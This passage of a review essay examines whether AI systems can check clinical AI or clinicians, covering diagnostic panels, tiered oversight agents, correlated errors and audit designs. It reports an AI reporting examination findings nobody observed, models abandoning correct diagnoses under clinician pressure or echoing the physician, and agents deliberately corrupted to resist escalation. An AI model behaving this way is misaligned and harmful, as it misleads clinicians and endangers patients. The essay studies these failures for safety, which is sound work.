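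Even with the Planner, the system earned 67% of the points for red flags and 51% for physical examination, compared with 87% and 73% for the physicians. It did not properly screen for self-harm in a case of depression. It also sometimes reported examination findings that nobody had observed, apparently because they fitted the usual course of such a case. Shah and colleagues call this *contextual completion* and consider it a new safety risk. A monitor that compared the Talker's statements with what had happened in the consultation should have caught it.

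The experiment shows that the Planner improves consultations, but not how well it catches errors. A system with a better interview plan would score higher even if the Planner never corrected a mistake. Measuring how well it catches errors would have required counting the Talker's mistakes and how many of them the Planner corrected.

### A panel of models

Microsoft's MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator, the system that far outscored physicians on 56 difficult cases, imitates a panel of doctors. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, explain that a single language model plays all five members:

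- **Dr. Hypothesis** ranks the three most likely diagnoses and updates their probabilities after each finding.
- **Dr. Test-Chooser** picks up to three tests that best separate those diagnoses.
- **Dr. Challenger** looks for contradictory evidence and proposes tests that could prove the leading diagnosis wrong.
- **Dr. Stewardship** objects to expensive tests that would add little.
- **Dr. Checklist** makes sure that the test names are valid and the reasoning is consistent.

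The panel debates, then agrees to ask a question, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. In one case, a man in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model, working alone, settled on antibiotic toxicity, ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests, and gave the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The panel, which also ran on o3, asked about hand sanitiser before ordering anything and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

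Over 304 published cases, o3 alone was right 78.6% of the time and the panel 81.9%. The difference of about ten cases was not statistically significant, but the panel cut the average cost from $7,850 to $4,735. A larger version ran several panels in parallel and had another panel choose among their diagnoses. It was right 85.5% of the time, a significant improvement, and made about a third fewer errors than o3 alone.

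Models gained an average of 11 percentage points from the panel, and weaker models gained more. But the models working alone had only a minimal prompt, so some of the gain may have come from better instructions. None of the 304 patients was healthy or had a harmless condition, so Nori and colleagues could not measure false alarms.

Extra computation may also explain part of the benefit of panels. Asking one model the same question several times and combining the answers can improve accuracy without any debate. Bokov and colleagues cite research suggesting that debate improves on this method much less than it improves on a single answer. They also cite a large benchmark of clinical agents in which accuracy improved only moderately, although the agents processed more than ten times as much text.

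Debate can also make an answer worse, because pressure to agree may silence a member who is right. If four members of a panel had blamed antibiotics and only one had correctly suspected hand sanitiser, the panel could have agreed on the wrong diagnosis.

Bokov and colleagues tested panels of AI models on 190 published hospital cases. Models playing different specialists each wrote an opinion, then reviewed and revised a joint report. The joint reports scored higher than the lead specialist's initial opinion on all five criteria used to score both. However, report quality depended more on the choice of model than on whether the reports followed a structured format.

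### Tiered Agentic Oversight

A hospital does not call a panel for every patient. A nurse handles routine problems, calls a doctor about worrying ones, and the doctor may call a specialist. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, built a checking system on the same principle. It assesses a case in five steps:

1. **Recruiting.** An agent reads the case and lists the expertise it needs, such as a pharmacist, a cardiologist or an ethicist. Language models then play these roles.
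2. **Routing.** Another agent assigns each expert to a tier. Tier 1 has up to three agents for quick screening, tier 2 up to two for specialist review, and tier 3 one for critical cases.
3. **Assessment.** Each agent gives a risk level from low to critical, its confidence in that level, its reasons, and a yes or no on whether to escalate. Agents in the same tier can discuss the case.
4. **Escalation.** The case can move up if any agent in the tier asks for it, or if the tier as a whole does. The next tier can accept the case or send it back with comments.
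5. **Final decision.** One more agent reads all the opinions and writes the final risk level and recommendation.

The higher tiers refused some cases, with tier 2 accepting 85% of the escalations it received and tier 3 accepting 70%. The system cannot add specialists partway through a review, so if a kidney problem emerges, it has no kidney specialist unless one was included at the start.

The system can also refer cases to a human clinician. It did so more often when the last agent to handle the case was very confident, mainly because those cases tended to be rated high or critical risk. This makes sense if the aim is for people to review the most dangerous cases, but it gives no protection when the agents confidently rate a dangerous case as low risk.

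In one test case, a physician had prescribed the wrong medicines to a 21-year-old woman with kidney failure and a pacemaker, and asked for a 50-word text message apologising to her. A pharmacist agent in tier 1 rated the case as high risk and escalated it. Tier 2 agreed, and tier 3 raised the risk to critical. The final recommendation was to investigate the error immediately, which is much more useful than an apology. But tier 3 also asked tier 2 to name the medicines in future cases, even though the physician's message had not named them.

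#### The five benchmarks

Kim and colleagues tested the system on five sets of questions:

- **MedSafetyBench** contains requests for unethical or unsafe medical help, which a model should refuse. Two other language models score the replies from 1 to 5.
- **LLM Red Teaming** contains realistic medical prompts from a workshop whose participants tried to provoke failures. A language model judges whether each reply is appropriate.
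- **SafetyBench** has multiple-choice questions about physical and mental health.
- **Medical Triage** asks who should get scarce care, and counts an answer as correct if it fits an assigned value such as fairness.
- **MM-SafetyBench** pairs text with images designed to trick a model into giving unsafe health advice.

The table shows the results when every method used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Higher scores are better. Kim and colleagues say that a lower MedSafetyBench score is safer, but they treat the highest scores as the best in their tables. "Best single-model method" is the best result from giving one model examples, safety instructions or several roles to play.

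| Benchmark | Model alone | Best single-model method | Debate among five agents | Tiered Agentic Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedSafetyBench (1 to 5) | 4.42 | 4.56 | 4.81 | 4.85 |
| LLM Red Teaming | 48.5% | 57.9% | 60.6% | 64.6% |
| SafetyBench | 90.8% | 91.3% | 86.0% | 92.0% |
| Medical Triage | 53.2% | 57.1% | 55.5% | 62.0% |
| MM-SafetyBench | 84.7% | 89.2% | 87.4% | 90.3% |

On the four benchmarks with percentage scores, the tiers reduced failures by a net 13% to 37% compared with the model alone. More than a third of the replies to the red-teaming prompts were still inappropriate.

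The system's lead over the next-best method was often small and depended on the model. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the system came first on four benchmarks. With o3, it came first on three, tied with debate on SafetyBench, and lost to a single model playing several roles on MedSafetyBench.

More agents did not always help. When five Gemini 2.0 Flash agents voted on the red-teaming prompts, 30% of the replies were appropriate, compared with 45% for one model alone.

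None of these benchmarks shows how many errors in patient care the system would prevent. Refusing to help a doctor falsify a record is a different skill from noticing a missed heart attack. The triage benchmark tests whether a decision follows a stated ethical value, so a high score does not mean the patients got the right treatment.

#### Removing and corrupting agents

Kim and colleagues reran MedSafetyBench with one tier removed at a time. Scores fell most without tier 1 and least without tier 3. They conclude that the first tier matters most, but removing tier 1 eliminated three agents, compared with two for tier 2 and one for tier 3, so some of the difference may come from the number of agents lost.

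A second experiment supports their conclusion better. Putting the strongest models in tier 1 and weaker ones above them worked almost as well as using the strongest models everywhere, and better than the reverse order. This result is expected because, under the escalation rule, a case reaches tier 2 only if a model in tier 1 raises a concern.

The researchers also corrupted some agents by telling them to favour low risk ratings, justify doing too little and resist escalation. The more agents they corrupted, the further the safety score fell, but it stayed above the scores of two other multi-agent systems. These errors came from the agents' instructions, but agents built on the same model can also share mistakes without being told to make them. Kim and colleagues list such correlated errors among the system's limitations.

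#### Adding doctors' feedback

In a small test with 20 triage scenarios, six doctors first decided each case themselves and then reviewed the system's reasoning and recommendation. The doctors were right 51.8% of the time on average. The system was right in 8 of the 20 cases (40%) on its own and in 12 (60%) with the doctors' feedback.

The feedback corrected 4 of the system's 12 errors and spoiled none of its 8 correct answers, so *r* was one third and *a* was zero. This result is encouraging for human review, but 20 cases is a very small sample. If feedback were as likely to spoil an answer as to correct one, all four changes would still go the same way about one time in eight.

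### Do automated graders agree with physicians?

A developer can validate a checker by having physicians grade some of the same outputs and measuring how often they agree with it. Microsoft did this for the Judge, the o3-based model that graded the diagnoses in its experiment. The Judge received the proposed diagnosis, the published correct diagnosis and the case file, and gave a score from 1 to 5 using a rubric written by physicians. A score of 4 or 5 counted as correct, because the patient's treatment would have been largely the same as with the correct diagnosis.

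Microsoft's in-house physicians independently graded 112 of these diagnoses, half from its best system and half from human doctors. They disagreed with the Judge on five, and in four they thought it had been too strict. The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two graders agree no more than by chance and 1 when they always agree. It was 0.70 for the system's diagnoses and 0.87 for the doctors', which Nori and colleagues consider strong agreement.

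The Judge had the right answer to compare against, which no checker has in a clinic. Deciding whether "infective endocarditis" and "bacterial endocarditis" mean the same disease is much easier than deciding whether the patient has it. In the thyroid case, a model with the biopsy report could grade the endocrinologist's opinion almost perfectly and still be unable to tell a cyst from a cancer on the ultrasound.

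Rare errors are also hard to measure with a small sample. If an AI is wrong in 1% of cases, 112 of its outputs would contain about one error, so a checker that approved every output would agree with the physicians 99% of the time.

Bokov and colleagues set aside 110 cases for physicians to rate and used those ratings to calibrate their AI judge. They cite studies in which some models agreed closely with physicians about the quality of clinical summaries. But they think AI graders still need to be compared with physicians' ratings, validated separately for each criterion, and tested for bias.

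Doctors sometimes disagree, which limits how well any grader can match them. In Kim's test, the six doctors agreed moderately on whether a case needed human oversight, poorly on whether the system's output was appropriate, and not at all on how confident they were that the system had dealt with the safety risks. In the AI co-clinician study, pairs of residents who played the same patient ranked the doctors and AI systems. Their rankings were similar on a detailed checklist but hardly matched on how clearly each had explained things. A checker is therefore easier to validate on a specific question, such as whether anyone asked about fever, than on whether a consultation was safe overall.

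### The case for AI checkers

An AI checker can read every case and does not get tired, so rare errors and lack of time, two of the problems that weaken clinicians' review, affect it much less. After passing 500 outputs in a row, it still applies the same instructions to the next one.

Kim and colleagues' tiered system is also cheap. On sample cases run with Gemini 2.0 Flash, it averaged about $0.0013 and 19 seconds per case, compared with about $0.0002 and under 4 seconds for a single model. At a 0.1% error rate and a 40% catch rate, checking the 2,500 cases needed to catch one error would cost about $3 with the tiered system, versus the $12,500 calculated earlier for physicians at $150 an hour.

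False alarms would raise that figure considerably. If the checker also flagged 2% of correct outputs, it would produce about 50 false alarms for every error it caught. At ten minutes each, resolving them would take a physician more than eight hours and cost $1,250. That is still a tenth of the cost of having physicians review everything, provided they resolve the alarms correctly. But physicians who see 50 false alarms for each real one may start to dismiss every alarm.

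Developers can test an AI checker on far more cases than any clinician could review. Running the tiered system on the 100,000 cases needed for a test at a 0.1% error rate would cost about $130, and developers could repeat the test after every update. However, the test would also require a reliable diagnosis for each case, and collecting those would cost far more than running the system.

### The case against

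An AI that checks a diagnosis only by reading records cannot examine the patient. In the Nairobi trial, a second AI could have repeated the warning about the baby's fast heart rate, but it could not have listened to his chest. AI co-clinician can see the patient through a camera, but the physicians in that study were clearly better at physical examination.

When an AI system is missing information, the system that checks it is often missing the same information. In the case of the wrong prescription, no tier knew which medicines the patient had taken, and escalating the case could not reveal them, but a clinician could have phoned her to ask. A checker with a source that the first model did not have, such as the pharmacy's records, can catch errors that a second reading of the same text would miss. Two models with the same information may also make the same mistake, and multiplying their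 error rates would then make the pair look safer than it is.

Nobody is personally accountable for the verdict either. A developer or hospital may answer for the system as a whole, but no person has judged that patient's case.

An AI checker also makes mistakes, so it seems to need a checker of its own, and so on. Each layer that catches some of the remaining errors also wrongly flags some correct answers. Hospitals can end this regress by having physicians check a random sample of the checker's decisions against patients' outcomes. The sample has to include outputs that the checker passed, because the errors it missed are among them. Other designs put a clinician at the end of the chain. Google Research's *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE* describes one such system, g-AMIE, which drafts a diagnosis and plan for a clinician to review.

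### Has an AI check replaced a clinician's?

None of the papers on these systems documents a deployment in which an AI's check has replaced a clinician's. In April 2026, Karthikesalingam and colleagues wrote that their research collaborations on AI co-clinician were not yet intended for diagnosis or treatment, and that they wanted such AI to work under a physician's authority. Nori and colleagues want to test Microsoft's orchestrator in everyday care first, and Kim and colleagues have not yet connected theirs to a working hospital record system. Bokov and colleagues mention a deployed system called CLARITY, in which several language-model agents help triage patients and direct them to care, but do not claim it has replaced a clinician's review.

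Google is also preparing a randomised study of conversational AI in virtual care. Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* describes a phased approach in which evidence on safety and usefulness from each stage guides the next. To show whether an AI could take over checking from a clinician, a study would have to compare the two on the same AI outputs and count the errors that each corrected, missed and introduced.

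## When do the checker and the checked make the same mistake?

A second check works best when the checker is right about the cases the first reader gets wrong. Suppose two AI models each misdiagnose 5% of patients. If their errors are unrelated, both will misdiagnose only 0.25% of patients (5% of 5%). If they always fail on the same patients, both will misdiagnose 5%, and the second model will be useless as a check.

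The share of cases in which both are wrong is the *double-fault rate*. It depends on the two error rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, and on ρ, the correlation between the errors. A ρ of 0 means that the errors are independent, so one reader's mistake tells you nothing about whether the other is wrong too. The formula is

P(both wrong) = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

The product *p*₁*p*₂ is the rate at which both would be wrong if their errors were independent, and the rest is the excess due to correlation. The table shows the results for two models that are each wrong in 5% of cases.

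| ρ | Both wrong | Compared with independent errors | Share of the first model's errors that the second gets right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | | 95% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 2.9 times | 85.5% |
| 0.3 | 1.7% | 6.7 times | 66.5% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 10.5 times | 47.5% |
| 1 | 5% | 20 times | 0% |

Correlation also limits how much a hospital gains from better models. If both models' error rates fall from 5% to 1%, joint failures fall by a factor of 25 if their errors are independent. With a correlation of ρ = 0.1, joint failures fall from 0.73% to 0.11%, a factor of less than seven.

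### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Software engineers faced this problem long before anyone used language models in medicine. They hoped to make critical systems safer by having several people write the same program separately, running all the versions together, and using the majority output when the results differed. The method depends on the versions failing independently.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the project with each other. The researchers accepted each program only after it passed 200 tests, then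 ran it on a million more.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 gave correct results on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have led to only about 126 such cases. On two of the tests, eight programs failed.

Some students had made the same mistake. One task was to decide whether three points lay on a straight line, which they do if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student checked for only one of these angles. As a result, one program failed 231 tests and another failed 37 of the same tests.

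However, programs with the same mistake did not always fail together. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. Each of their programs failed between 71 and 206 times as a result, but two or more of them failed on the same test only eight times. Two readers who are prone to the same type of error can still fail on different cases, so we have to compare them case by case to find out whether they fail together.

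Knight and Leveson caution that their result comes from one short program and may not apply to others. They conclude only that redundancy may improve reliability less than it would if failures were independent, not that redundancy is useless.

### Why hard cases cause joint failures

Two readers can make correlated errors without ever influencing each other, because some cases are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed this mathematically. For each input *x*, let θ(*x*) be the share of all possible programmers whose program would fail on it. If two programmers are chosen at random, the chance that both programs fail on *x* is θ(*x*)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

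P(both wrong) = *p*² + Var(θ),

where *p* is the average failure rate and Var(θ) is the variance of difficulty from one input to another. The errors are independent only if the variance is zero, which means that every input is equally hard.

Suppose two readers diagnose the same patients. 90% of the patients are easy to diagnose, and each reader gets 1% of them wrong. The other 10% are hard, and each reader gets 41% of them wrong. Each reader is then wrong in 5% of cases overall. Although the readers work separately, both are wrong in about 1.7% of cases, nearly seven times the 0.25% predicted by multiplying their error rates. The correlation between their errors is about 0.3, and almost all the shared errors are among the hard patients.

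This example assumes that the same patients are hard for both readers. If each reader instead found a separate 10% of patients hard, both would be wrong in only 0.09% of cases, which is lower than if their errors were independent. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to programs developed by different methods and showed that this difference makes joint failures less likely. This is the main theoretical reason to pair an AI with a clinician instead of another AI. A clinician has learned medicine differently and can examine the patient, so may find different cases hard.

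### Do language models share their mistakes?

Using models from different companies does not make their errors independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from one leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked a wrong answer at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but more accurate models also shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

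When Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grader marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake, so it overrated models less accurate than itself.

The 60% figure differs from ρ, which measures how often both models are wrong, whether or not they give the same answer. Both matter to a hospital that compares two models' diagnoses. If a patient has a clot in the lung and the models' diagnoses are pneumonia and heart attack, the disagreement at least prompts someone to look again, but if both diagnoses are pneumonia, the error goes unnoticed.

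Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimated ρ for some of the strongest recent models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had to choose the better of two responses to a prompt, and each was right 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Across the six leading models in the study, errors were about as correlated between models from different companies (0.42) as between Google's Gemini models (0.40).

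A leading model's errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of smaller, freely downloadable models, but the smaller models were right 66% of the time. The table applies the formula to 1,000 such choices by a model that is right 92% of the time and so makes 80 errors.

| Second model | Errors it disagrees with | Correct answers it disagrees with |
|---|---|---|
| Another leading model (92% right, ρ = 0.56) | 32 | 32 |
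| A smaller model (66% right, ρ = 0.07) | 44 | 304 |

The smaller model catches more errors but raises almost ten times as many false alarms, so hospitals can't choose a checker by its independence alone.

Adding more models doesn't solve the problem either. Hossain and colleagues calculated that ten smaller AI judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 judges with unrelated errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine judges from seven model families was right 72.0% of the time on one language task, while the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. A panel can even do worse than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models voting together answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best model alone answered 90.5% correctly. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but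 it was often outvoted.

Some evidence points the other way. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, had AI models look for 150 errors planted in 30 texts written by Claude (code, tutorials and presentation scripts). Two reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while a pair of reviews, one by Claude and one by another company's model, found 56.7%. But two reviews by that company's strongest model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the improvement may have come from using a better reviewer, not from using a different one. The study has one author and has not been peer reviewed.

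None of these experiments involved diagnosing patients, so the correlations could be higher or lower in medicine. The results are still a good reason not to assume that a second company's model gives an independent opinion.

### Do physicians and models fail on the same patients?

The most direct evidence on diagnosis comes from *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025), which compared physicians with five language models on 2,133 written cases. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, each listed the five most likely diagnoses, while the physicians could list one or several.

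The models left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases. When a model missed it, an individual physician named it 30% to 38% of the time, usually in first place, and a group of five physicians named it 55% to 65% of the time. This helps explain the study's main result, that groups combining physicians and AI were the most accurate.

The models agreed with each other more than they agreed with physicians, especially when both diagnoses were wrong. A physician and a model were therefore less likely than two models to make the same mistake. A hospital would notice a larger share of joint errors by comparing a physician's diagnosis with a model's than by comparing the diagnoses of two models.

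The physicians' errors were correlated with the models'. Physicians left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 49% of cases, and the best model did so in 34%. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed it in about 17% of cases. The published percentages imply that both missed it in about 24%, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3. Physicians may have missed some diagnoses because they gave shorter lists.

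The cases came from an online platform whose editors may have favoured instructive cases over the routine ones clinicians mostly see. Zöller and colleagues think the benefit of combining physicians and AI would probably be smaller in practice. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may misdiagnose fewer patients or different ones.

A more recent study suggests that AI systems and physicians still get some of the same cases wrong. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) tested five AI systems, including a medical product called Doctorina, on 150 primary-care cases. All five gave the wrong leading diagnosis in eight cases. Even if each system had been wrong a third of the time, independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case on average. In seven of the eight, every physician who answered was also wrong, so a human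 check would not have helped. However, when everyone disagrees with the official answer, the case description may lack vital information or the official answer may be wrong.

### Shared blind spots in mammography

Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues (2024), in *AI for interpreting screening mammograms*, studied 729 women in Australia with breast cancer whose previous screening mammogram had been passed as normal by two radiologists. Experts who later reviewed those mammograms judged that about a quarter of the cancers had been visible and should have been caught.

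Two AI models detected 83% and 80% of the cancers that radiologists had missed, compared with 90% and 87% of those that screening had detected. The models were therefore about 1.6 times as likely to miss a cancer if the radiologists had also missed it. They also did worse on tumours whose location the experts disagreed about.

The AI still found about four in five of the cancers that two radiologists had overlooked, so their mistakes overlap only partly. But these figures cover only women with cancer, so they don't show how many healthy women the AI would have called back for unnecessary tests.

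Human readers don't make mistakes independently either. Jiang and colleagues cite a study of more than 400,000 women in which individual radiologists detected 73% of cancers. If two radiologists' misses were independent, about 7% of cancers would be missed by both. Double reading followed by a discussion missed 15%. Some of that gap may come from radiologists who spotted a cancer but were talked out of it in the discussion.

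Human errors also overlapped in a cancer-diagnosis experiment described in *Tool and Trainer?* (2025). Participants working without AI were right 67.8% of the time on average. Majority votes raised this to 70.5%, but would have reached 75.6% if the participants' errors had been independent. The fair comparison for an AI checker is therefore a human checker whose errors also overlap with the first reader's.

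### When the checker gives in

A checker that would be right on its own can still fail if it sees the other's wrong answer and switches to it. Automation bias leads clinicians to do this, and language models can adopt clinicians' answers in much the same way. In a trial by Everett and colleagues, a model that answered second often repeated the clinician's diagnoses.

*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 versions of eight models on 61 difficult published cases. Each model first diagnosed the patient alone, then saw a clinician's reasoning and was told to do its own analysis. When that reasoning left out the correct diagnosis, the models became an average of 5.4 percentage points less likely to include it in their own lists. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o and close to zero for Gemini 3 Pro.

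In the same study, a simulated clinician argued with the models. When GPT-4o had the right diagnosis and the clinician argued for a plausible wrong one, GPT-4o gave up the right one 97% of the time. Versions of GPT-5 that reason before answering did so only 6% to 7% of the time. But these versions also resisted correction when they were wrong and the clinician was right, accepting it only 26% to 28% of the time. GPT-4o always accepted it.

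Suppose a clinician and a model are each wrong in 10% of cases and their errors are independent. Both are wrong in 1% of cases, and in another 9% only the clinician is wrong, so the model could correct the mistake. If the model switches to the clinician's answer in 6% of those correctable cases, both end up wrong in about 1.5% of all cases. If it switches in 97% of them, both end up wrong in about 9.7% of all cases, and the model provides almost no check on the clinician.

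GPT-5's resistance to changing its answer is mostly an advantage when it checks a clinician. It is less useful when the model makes the diagnosis and the clinician tries to correct it by discussion, although a clinician with the authority to overrule the model does not need to change its answer. Hospitals can also reduce the problem through the instructions they give the model. Lopez and colleagues found that adding a note that the clinician was unsure recovered the lost accuracy in all three models they tested it on, at least for including the right diagnosis somewhere in the list.

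### An audit of joint errors

A hospital can measure how much its clinicians' errors overlap with a model's before it starts using the model. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) proposes an audit in which clinicians record a diagnosis and plan without AI. The hospital runs a fixed version of the model on the same information, then scores both against a reference standard chosen in advance. Each case falls into one of four cells, shown here with numbers from the paper's invented example of 1,000 cases.

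| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Clinician right** | 845 | 60 |
| **Clinician wrong** | 80 | 15 |

The model could help correct the clinician in the 80 cases where only the clinician is wrong. In the 60 where only the model is wrong, clinicians who defer to it would adopt its error. In the remaining 15, both are wrong, so neither can correct the other. This breakdown can't be worked out from accuracy alone, since two models that are each 90% accurate could differ greatly in how many of the clinicians' errors they share.

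Overall, the clinician is wrong in 9.5% of cases and the model in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases, or about seven patients in 1,000. Here both are wrong in 1.5% of cases, 2.1 times the rate independence predicts, even though the correlation between their errors is only about 0.10. Most people would call that correlation weak, and a hospital might easily dismiss it.

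The model in this example would still be a useful check, because it is right in 80 of the 95 cases the clinician gets wrong. If their errors were independent, it would be right in about 88. The correlation therefore roughly doubles the number of cases both get wrong, from about 7 to 15.

Amoei and colleagues suggest that a hospital could reject a model if the double-fault rate is more than 1.2 times the rate expected under independence. This limit is very strict. At the error rates in their example, it allows a correlation between errors of only about 0.02, and Eckhardt and Lee's argument implies that most pairs will exceed that just because some patients are harder to diagnose than others. The physicians and the best model in Zöller's study would also fail, with a ratio of about 1.4. A hospital that applied the rule literally could reject a tool that could correct most of its clinicians'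 mistakes.

A limit on serious joint errors would be more closely tied to patients' safety. Amoei and colleagues recommend adding a similar measure, a separate, tighter ceiling for cases that could cause serious harm. They would also send disagreements between the clinician and the model to a second, uninvolved clinician.

### Why the audit needs so many cases

Joint errors are rare, so a hospital needs many cases to measure them. Amoei and colleagues calculate that a pair with independent errors would pass their test in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases. Such a pair would average about seven joint errors per audit, but the hospital could be confident that the true rate was below the limit only if it found two or fewer. With 20,000 cases, the pair would still pass only 60% of the time. If an expert needed ten minutes to establish the correct diagnosis for each case, the larger audit would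 take more than 3,300 hours.

The more accurate the clinician and the model are, the harder it is to test whether their errors are independent, because there are fewer shared errors to count. If each were wrong in 1% of cases, independent errors would coincide about once in 10,000 cases. Engineers have met the same obstacle in aircraft and other life-critical systems. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that testing cannot establish that separately written programs fail independently when failures have to be extremely rare.

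A smaller audit can still be useful. In the example with 1,000 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the double-fault rate runs from 0.9% to 2.5%. That is enough to show that the errors overlap more than independence predicts, though not by how much. If the result is unclear, Amoei and colleagues advise the hospital to collect more cases or restrict the model to the kinds of patients for whom the overlap is small.

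The results also go out of date. An update can make a model more accurate on average while concentrating its remaining errors among patients whom clinicians also misdiagnose. The hospital would have to repeat the audit after each major update, which is hardest when the vendor updates often. It would also need a second round in which clinicians use the model, because the first shows only which errors the model could correct, not whether clinicians would accept the corrections.

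The audit is still a proposal. As far as Amoei and colleagues know, nobody has published the four numbers for unaided clinicians and a fixed language model on a hospital's own cases.

### Could an AI replace the human checker?

The choice between a human and an AI checker depends on accuracy as well as independence. The table applies the formula to 1,000 diagnoses by an AI that gets 50 of them wrong. The error rates are invented. The correlation of 0.5 between two AI models is close to what Hossain and colleagues found for leading models, and the correlation of 0.3 between a clinician and an AI is close to the figure implied by Zöller's study.

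| Checker | Checker's own error rate | ρ | AI errors the checker gets right | Correct diagnoses the checker gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second AI | 5% | 0.5 | 24 | 24 |
| Clinician | 10% | 0.3 | 25 | 75 |
| Clinician | 10% | 0.1 | 38 | 88 |
| Clinician | 20% | 0.3 | 14 | 164 |

A clinician who is wrong twice as often as the second AI can catch as many of the first AI's errors, or considerably more if the clinician's errors are only weakly correlated with the first AI's. But a clinician who is wrong in 20% of cases catches fewer than the second AI, despite being more independent of the first. The clinicians also disagree with more of the first AI's correct diagnoses than the second AI does, and someone has to resolve each disagreement without rejecting the correct diagnosis.

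These figures assume that the clinician makes a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. In ordinary review the clinician usually sees the AI's answer first, and the heart-sound experiment showed that physicians may then abandon a correct judgement. That would raise the correlation between their errors and the AI's, and remove much of the benefit of a human check. Hospitals can reduce this effect by changing how clinicians work, but they have little control over errors that two models share from training.

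The evidence undermines the claim that a second AI is a safe checker because it comes from another company or because multiplying the two error rates gives a tiny number. It does not show that clinicians are always better checkers than AI. A hospital could use its audit cases to compare the two directly.

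## Which review designs keep human judgement effective?

Hospitals decide when a clinician sees the AI's answer, what the screen shows beside it, and which cases reach the clinician. A good review design raises *r*, the share of the AI's errors that clinicians correct, without much increasing *a*, the share of its correct outputs that they wrongly change. Researchers have tested several designs in randomised experiments, nearly all with written or simulated cases. Few of these experiments measured *r* and *a* separately, so a design with a good average score may still let most errors through.

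### Who should answer first?

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested two orders of work with 70 US physicians, using the same written cases as Goh's trial. Physicians in Goh's trial had to rely on their own prompting skill, but here GPT-4 had fixed instructions to analyse each case itself, compare its analysis with the physician's, list where they agreed and disagreed, and criticise each diagnosis.

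One group of physicians saw the AI's analysis before writing their own answers. The other group answered first using the usual reference sources, then pasted the case and their answers into the system and kept or revised what they had written. Physicians averaged 75% with the usual sources alone, 82% when they saw the AI's analysis second and 85% when they saw it first. The AI alone averaged 87%. The 3-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that most affect a patient, the group that saw the AI's analysis first scored about 9 points higher.

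The trial doesn't show that physicians review better when the AI goes first, because the AI was more accurate than they were and anyone who followed it more closely would usually score higher. The researchers planted no errors in the AI's advice. One physician noticed that the AI had said a patient had a fever when the recorded temperature was only 99.6°F, but the researchers don't report how many similar mistakes other physicians missed.

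The AI's second opinion sometimes made physicians' answers worse. After they saw it, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 (about 8%), and stayed the same in 83.

The order also affected the AI's answers. The AI was instructed to analyse the case before considering the physician's answer, but it did not always do so. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Everett and colleagues sampled 29 encounters from each group, all on the same two cases. When the AI answered second, its supposedly independent list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of encounters. When it answered first, its list contained all three diagnoses of a physician from the other group in only 3%. A physician who shares their diagnoses before asking for the AI's opinion may therefore take its agreement as confirmation when it is partly repeating their answer.

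The sample is small, but the problem has a simple technical solution. The software can send the model the case without the physician's answer, store the model's diagnosis, and reveal it only after the physician has recorded their own, so that neither influences the other's first answer. No group in the trial worked this way.

### Judging before seeing the AI

*Cognitive forcing* means adding a step that makes the clinician think independently, such as recording a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. Half of the participants in the heart-sound study worked this way, but they did not become more accurate overall.

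In the last block, where every AI answer was wrong, Schlicker and colleagues found that participants who had judged first got 52% of the recordings right and accepted the AI's wrong answer on the other 48%. Those who saw the AI's answer straight away got 65% right. The size of the gap is uncertain because each group had only about 24 people, but judging first clearly did not stop participants from accepting wrong answers. In 2014, Sherbino and colleagues similarly found that teaching medical students cognitive forcing strategies did not reduce their diagnostic errors.

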